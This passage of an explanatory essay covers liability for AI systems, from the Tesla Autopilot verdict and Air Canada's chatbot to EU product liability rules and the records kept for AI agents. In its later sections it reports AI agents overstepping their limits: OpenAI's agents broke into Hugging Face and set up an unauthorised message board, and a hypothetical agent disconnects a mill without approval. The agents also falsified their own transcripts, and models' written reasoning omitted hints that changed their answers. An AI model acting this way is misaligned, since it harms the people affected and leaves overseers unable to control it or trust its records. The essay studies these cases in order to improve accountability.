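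Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's motion. The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where business groups argued that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang (2026), *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

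Tesla has also challenged the size of the punitive award. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based on the $42.6 million Tesla owes, it is about $128 million and the award exceeds it. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million and the award is well below it.

In Tempe, the company's recordings became the main evidence against its own driver. In Florida, Tesla's data helped the plaintiffs, but only after they paid an expert to show that it existed. Someone with less money or a smaller claim might have had to accept Tesla's answer that it had no such record.

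### Can a company blame its chatbot?

In a dispute with a customer, Air Canada tried to treat its own chatbot as a third party. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

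In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the page the chatbot linked to, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot showing what the chatbot told him. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

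The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in that case answered the customer without an employee involved. But if an agent had read the customer the same wrong answer, the airline would ordinarily have been liable for that mistake too.

Constantino (2025) similarly concludes in *Accountable AI* that, under EU law, both the developer and the deployer must answer for software because it has no legal capacity to be held accountable. He warns that describing AI as fully autonomous could help them avoid responsibility. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian system that miscalculated welfare debts and left people to prove that they owed nothing, much as the sub-postmasters had to explain Horizon's shortfalls. After a Federal Court ruling in 2019, the government had to return money it had collected unlawfully.

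### When a score is already the decision

A company that sells scores can argue that its customer makes the decision, which is a more plausible defence than Air Canada had. The EU Court of Justice rejected that defence for some scores in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that the lender had made the decision.

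Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

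The court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it couldn't give, because only SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score. SCHUFA would also avoid Article 22 merely because a bank employee took the last step. A company in its position must now qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. Depending on the exception, it must also provide safeguards such as human review.

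The same reasoning could apply to a benefits tool from an outside provider if officials refused nearly everyone with a high risk score. It doesn't apply to the busbar split, which isn't a decision about a person's data. The court didn't say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't settle whether officials did so, but records of the other evidence they consulted would help a court decide.

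In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Most claims against deployers and human operators are for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand suggested a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. When the test is applied to a single precaution, P is the amount by which that precaution lowers the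 probability of harm. Judges usually instruct American juries to consider what a reasonable person would do, so the formula is more a way of analysing a case than a calculation jurors perform.

Suppose an outage costs €2 million, and the grid company could send every failed switch test to the control room for €15,000 a year. Doing so would lower the yearly chance of an outage from a bad split from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 2% of €2 million, or €40,000 a year, which is more than the €15,000 cost, so the company is negligent if it doesn't send them. A second dispatcher on every shift would cost €400,000 a year and lower the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. That would save only €10,000 a year, so the formula doesn't require it.

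The dispatcher's burden is mostly time. If phoning the substation before a split takes a minute, and the overloaded line has a 0.1% chance of tripping during that minute, the expected cost of the delay is 0.1% of €2 million, or €2,000.

| What the dispatcher knows | Burden of the call | Expected loss the call avoids | Is the call due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch failed its last test, so the call lowers the chance of an outage by 5 percentage points | €2,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
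| Nothing is known to be wrong with the switch, so the call lowers it by 0.05 points | €2,000 | €1,000 | No |
| The switch failed its last test, but the line is near its limit and waiting adds a 20% chance of a trip | €400,000 | €100,000 | No |

The first two rows differ only in whether somebody told the dispatcher about the test. If a company saves €15,000 by not passing on the results, it is therefore harder to call its dispatcher careless, and more of the fault falls on the company.

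Real cases rarely come with such numbers, and opaque AI makes them harder to find. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts with the burden, meaning the cost of taking a precaution. An engineer can work out why a bolt broke and price a thicker one, but when a neural network misses a tumour, even its developer may not know which change would have prevented the mistake, so nobody can price the precaution. A doctor may also be unable to check each result by eye if the hospital bought the tool because it detects patterns that people can't see. Courts may then rely on hindsight and treat the accident as proof that someone was careless.

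Htin's argument is strongest for a single output. A hospital can still test the tool on a few hundred old scans with known diagnoses, at a known cost, but the probability of error is hard to estimate. Finding no errors in 150 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. If each error costs €1 million, the expected loss per scan could range from almost nothing to €20,000, so a court could justify very different amounts of checking.

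Htin would replace the unknown burden with the cost of following a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. If nobody could explain a harm, the developer would be presumed negligent unless it could prove it had followed such a standard. That would give companies a clearer target, but a company could document every step and still sell a poor tool. Htin would also have deployers design the work around what people can do, train staff for the AI's failures, and share the duty of monitoring the AI with the developer. A hospital that had done none of this could hardly argue that its radiologist should have caught the mistake.

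### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An injured person may not have to prove negligence if a product was defective. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 directive on defective products and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. If a state is late, an injured person usually can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

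The new rules treat software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. They exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how the product might keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

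One missed haemorrhage doesn't prove that a scan-reading tool is defective, because no such tool finds every haemorrhage. A patient would have a stronger case if the provider had claimed that its tool found 95% of small haemorrhages and hospital records showed that it found only 70%.

To get the provider's evidence, the patient must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

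- the provider fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Htin describes this as a presumption that follows from complexity, but complexity alone does not trigger it. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

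According to the directive's recitals, the second presumption covers a product that lacks legally required logging. For most high-risk AI, that will matter only once the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act applies. A grid assistant first sold in November 2027 could be exempt from that duty for years but would come under the new liability rules immediately. If the provider had kept no logs, it would have none to withhold, so a claimant would probably have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

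The radiologist's mistake also doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies divide it among themselves. Under rules like these, Tesla would have owed the Benavides plaintiffs the whole $129 million in compensation and could have tried to recover McGee's share from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

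Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose freezer thawed in the outage might have a claim if a defect in the assistant caused the outage. A factory that lost a day's production would not, nor would someone whose only complaint was discrimination by a benefits tool.

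The directive also leaves out most deployers. A hospital that only uses a tool is not its manufacturer, though it can be liable as one if it substantially modifies the tool. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume a link between the fault and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims against hospitals, grid companies and their staff therefore still depend on national law, without the presumptions that help claimants against providers.

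### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

Contracts and insurance often change who bears the cost after a court divides fault. Suppose a patient wins €1 million and collects it all from the hospital. A court would put 60% of the fault on the AI provider and 40% on the hospital, so the hospital could normally recover €600,000 from the provider. But their contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, €100,000, which leaves the hospital with €900,000. If the hospital has liability insurance with a €50,000 deductible, the insurer pays €850,000 of that.

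An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, and either the AI provider or the hospital may have to give one. A large hospital group might make the provider promise to pay any claim that a wrong analysis causes. A provider with more bargaining power might make the hospital promise to pay whenever staff haven't checked the output. Under the second kind of clause, a requirement for human oversight protects the provider financially even if it protects few patients.

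These agreements bind only the parties to them, so a patient who never signed one can still sue the provider. The new directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. British law similarly bars a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, though two companies can agree which of them ultimately pays. The directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its own product agree in advance not to recover compensation from that supplier.

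Human operators usually have the least power to negotiate, but employment law often protects them. In most legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. Some systems also limit how much the employer can then claim back from the employee. In German labour courts, employees owe nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually the full amount for gross negligence or intent, although the courts can reduce the full amount if it would ruin the employee. A German grid company therefore couldn't use an employment contract to make dispatchers pay for every override that went wrong.

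Insurance spreads the loss further and can encourage precautions. Htin compares premiums to the Hand formula, because a company will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the reduction in its premium. This incentive works only if insurers have enough data to price the risk and are willing to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A hospital with a similar exclusion for its scan-reading tool would pay the whole €900,000 itself.

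Some penalties can't be shifted to an insurer or employer. Florida doesn't let a company insure itself against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so Tesla itself would have to pay whatever remains of the $200 million after the appeal. Criminal penalties also stay with the person convicted, so Uber could settle with Herzberg's family but couldn't take on Vasquez's probation.

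## What changes when the AI acts instead of advising?

A court dividing fault for a bad recommendation can usually start from one piece of advice and one human response. When an AI agent does the work itself, it may take hundreds of actions, with a person making decisions at only a few of those steps. To judge what went wrong, a court or regulator needs to know who allowed the agent to act, what that permission covered, and which action exceeded it.

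### From one decision to a path of actions

In the invented outage, the assistant proposed a busbar split and the dispatcher responded 75 seconds later. An agent with the same problem might read the measurements, get a weather forecast from another agent, open a switch, check the result and then order a cut in generation. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call such a sequence an execution path. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A language model chooses each step during the run, so the same agent may take a different path the next time it does the same task.

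Some violations are visible only in an agent's whole sequence of actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential database and to send email, but reading the database and then emailing someone outside the company could leak secrets. Ordinary access control would allow both actions because it judges each kind of action regardless of what came before. Kaptein and colleagues want separate software to check every proposed step by estimating the probability that it breaks a rule, given which agent is acting, what it has already done, and the state of the organisation, including what other agents have done. They offer no experiments, so it is unclear how accurate such estimates would be.

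### What the record must add

For each decision a person makes, an agent's record needs fields similar to the 12 described earlier for human decisions. It also needs an account of the agent's authority and of what the agent did between those decisions.

This account should begin before the agent acts. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes first recording the agent's objectives, constraints and permissions, then its actions, tool use, and any human approvals or overrides. In the paper's illustrative log, an email agent must get approval "after email is generated", and a language model decides whether that condition has been met. An auditor would therefore have to check whether the software asked for approval when it should have, and how the person answered.

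A company may run 50 copies of an agent at once, so a product name isn't enough to identify one. The record should identify the individual run, the model version and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. It should also state who authorized the agent, what they allowed it to do and when the permission expires. If an agent uses the dispatcher's own login, the log will show the agent's switching as the dispatcher's. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, therefore recommends credentials that identify the agent separately from the person it acts for.

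Each use of a tool needs a log entry with its exact parameters and its effect, because a control system can accept an order to open a switch and the switch can still stick. Hand-offs between agents need entries too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes every hand-off as a potential accountability gap, because organisations rarely specify who answers for what the next agent does. The entry for a hand-off should include the instruction and any limits that came with it.

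Finally, the record should preserve what an approver saw and, if that was a summary the agent wrote, the exact action behind it.

### A plan that one step exceeds

Suppose the grid company later lets an agent operate switches and cut generation. A second agent handles large customers and may disconnect them in an emergency. One afternoon, a line is carrying 104% of its rating.

| Time | Event | Details in the record |
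|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Supervisor sets the task | Keep the line below 95% until 19:00 by switching or cutting generation |
| 15:02 | Grid agent proposes a plan | Split a busbar; cut up to 40 MW; forecast loading 93% |
| 15:04 | Dispatcher approves the plan | Both steps and the forecast were on the screen for 50 seconds |
| 15:06 | Grid agent splits the busbar | Loading falls to 99% |
| 15:10 | Grid agent cuts 40 MW | Loading falls to 96% |
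| 15:12 | Grid agent hands over to the customer agent | "Find another 10 MW of relief"; no limits attached |
| 15:13 | Customer agent disconnects a paper mill | Loading falls to 94%; no approval requested |

The mill loses a production run worth €30,000. The line was already below its rating, at 96%, so there was no emergency and the grid agent had time to ask for help. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn of this kind of result, where individually authorised steps add up to an outcome nobody approved.

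The dispatcher bears the least responsibility. The plan on the screen included nothing about customers, and nothing alerted the dispatcher in the minute between the hand-off and the disconnection. This would be different if the plan had included "other measures as needed", or if a warning had appeared in time to stop the customer agent.

The supervisor named the permitted methods but didn't say what should happen if they failed. Adding "stop and ask if the plan doesn't work" might have saved the mill's production run. Whether the supervisor should have known to add this depends on the company's training.

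The grid company has more to explain, because it let the customer agent disconnect people without requiring someone to confirm an emergency first, and it let one agent pass a task to another without passing on its limits. It could have found both problems in a simulator. The mill will also complain to the company, however the company divides the blame among its staff.

The provider's share of the blame depends partly on what it promised about the approval button. If it said that its agents stay within an approved plan, it has to answer for a defect. If it warned in its instructions that approval doesn't restrict other agents, the grid company is more at fault. If the two agents came from different providers, each provider could claim that its product worked as designed. The agents can't share the blame, because they have nothing that a penalty could take away.

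If the log lacked entries for the task, the approval and the hand-off, an investigator would see only that an authorised agent had disconnected a customer. The log would fail Janssen's test of adequacy, because it would look the same if the dispatcher had agreed to the disconnection.

### Why frequent approval requests can weaken review

The company could require the dispatcher's approval for every step its agents take. If the agents handled 40 tasks in an eight-hour shift, with 12 steps per task, the dispatcher would get 480 requests, or one a minute. If one request in 200 should be refused, that would be two or three per shift. Because these are so rare, a dispatcher who has just approved 150 harmless steps may approve the next one without reading it.

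The available data on how people respond when an AI asks permission to act comes mostly from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show how many requests users should have refused.

A separate Anthropic analysis that year found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Bengio and colleagues take this to mean that oversight changes form as people gain experience. That seems plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit before anyone uses the code. A control room is different because a customer loses power as soon as an agent disconnects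 them.

Asking for approval less often may therefore improve review. Bengio and colleagues describe a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any others the user specifies. Under that rule, the customer agent should have asked for approval before disconnecting the mill. But whoever decides what counts as high-stakes also decides which actions nobody will review, so the record should name that person and state the threshold they set.

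Even well-chosen approval requests can mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An approver who can open the exact parameters and has time to read them has some protection against a false summary.

### Who should keep which part of the record

Auditability is one of ten principles in Bengio and colleagues' report. It means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the task and afterwards. The report divides the work among:

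- agent developers, who build logs of inputs, tool calls, parameters, outcomes and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them;
- deployers, who adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs from tampering and use them for alerts;
- whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks between agents, who keeps the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

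The last duty matters most in the paper mill case. The grid agent's developer could have logged the request for 10 MW, and the customer agent's developer could have logged the disconnection, without either log showing that the request led to the disconnection. If the grid company runs the orchestration layer, it has to connect the two logs. If a cloud company runs the layer, the grid company needs a contract that gives it access to the combined trail.

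This division covers record-keeping but not payment for damage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage. Their report is also non-binding guidance.

Governments have begun working on how to identify AI agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, organisations should track each agent and establish who is accountable for it under the Singapore framework. In the United States, NIST launched a standards initiative for agents in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is studying how to identify and authorise them. China's internet regulator issued guidance in May 2026 calling for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. A Chinese standards committee is also drafting rules for agent identity codes.

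A registration number can lead an investigator to an agent's developer, but it doesn't show what the agent did at a particular time. A 2026 standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, requires logs of security-critical actions. According to the text quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, those logs must include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome, but the list doesn't include what the approver saw.

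### What a signed record can and cannot establish

*Agentic process evidence*, from the software company JFrog, proposes a way to trace a piece of work back to the agents that contributed to it. The harness logs each agent session. When the work, such as a change to a program, is finished, separate software signs a statement that links the result to those logs and includes a hash of each log. If someone later discovers that a tool was compromised, the company can search for every session that used it and every result those sessions affected.

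A valid signature identifies the signer and, like an intact hash chain, reveals later changes, but it doesn't show that the signed statement is true or complete. In the paper mill case, a signed log of the grid agent's session could be genuine and still omit the disconnection, because the customer agent carried it out in another session. JFrog's format has a field that links a session to the one that started it, but the field is optional.

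The paper therefore treats a missing record as a failure. Before a company releases new code, a check should block any change without valid evidence. The check needs careful setup because GitHub, a widely used platform for storing code, treats a skipped check as passed.

Every statement must also name an "owner", the user accountable for the work, but a reviewer is usually optional. In one sample, an agent writes code without human review, and the owner is the person whose identity it runs under. In another, the owner and reviewer are the same person. The owner field gives investigators someone to ask, but it doesn't show that the owner understood the work or could have stopped it. The paper doesn't report tests of the system in use, so it is unknown how often real teams would fill in these fields accurately.

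### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The largest public test of such records came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI invited three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate.

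*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them took part in the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board, about 700 by the investigators' estimate, had joined the attack. The investigators also estimated that about 60% of the board's messages and files related to the attack.

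Both figures are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had to reconstruct the timestamps, and their data was missing some messages, partly because the agents being studied also used other boards.

The records showed how agents had delegated work to each other. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. One agent started the board to ask for help, and another with the same task became a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. No person had authorised these assignments, so a record should keep "assigned by" separate from "authorised by". For these nine agents, the first field would contain another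 agent's name and the second would be empty.

The agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. *Agentic process evidence* requires companies to keep logs where agents can't reach them. Its samples keep them in Artifactory, a JFrog product for storing software. OpenAI's agents ran their message board on OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, so a company that adopts the design should test whether its agents can write to the log store.

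The investigation gives a clearer account of what the agents did than of who at OpenAI should have stopped them. OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on earlier signs of similar behaviour. OpenAI had developed the agents, deployed them and set their tasks, so there is little doubt that it is the organisation accountable for them. A regulator would still want to know which employees saw the warnings and whether they had the authority to stop the tests.

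Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that fear of discouraging future invitations influenced some of their editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in transport accidents. METR itself says that a thorough investigation would require interviewing staff, rerunning the models and searching the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

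More access would help only if someone used it. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare portal breach, even though it already had the logs.

### An agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues used this reasoning to investigate why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

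A model's output can depend on things its written reasoning leaves out, even when that reasoning looks like the explanation a dispatcher types after an override. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions and examined cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, but Bengio and colleagues still warned in July 2026 that written reasoning does not always match the process behind an answer.

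An agent's reasoning can also be wrong about the facts. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face case wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but OpenAI had not built that check. The investigators also couldn't work out what some passages meant. If an agent writes that a scorer will read its reasoning, an investigator has to consider whether the agent wrote that reasoning to satisfy the scorer.

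An agent's reasoning can be useful as a warning even if it doesn't prove why the agent later acted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes plans to monitor agents' reasoning more closely. If an agent writes about breaking into another company's system, that is a good reason to pause it.

Proof of why an agent acted has to come from something other than the agent's own statements. Suppose the customer agent had written "The mill has agreed to be disconnected." An investigator would look for the contract, or for a message from the mill agreeing to it. If neither exists, the grid company can't use the agent's sentence to show that anyone asked the mill.
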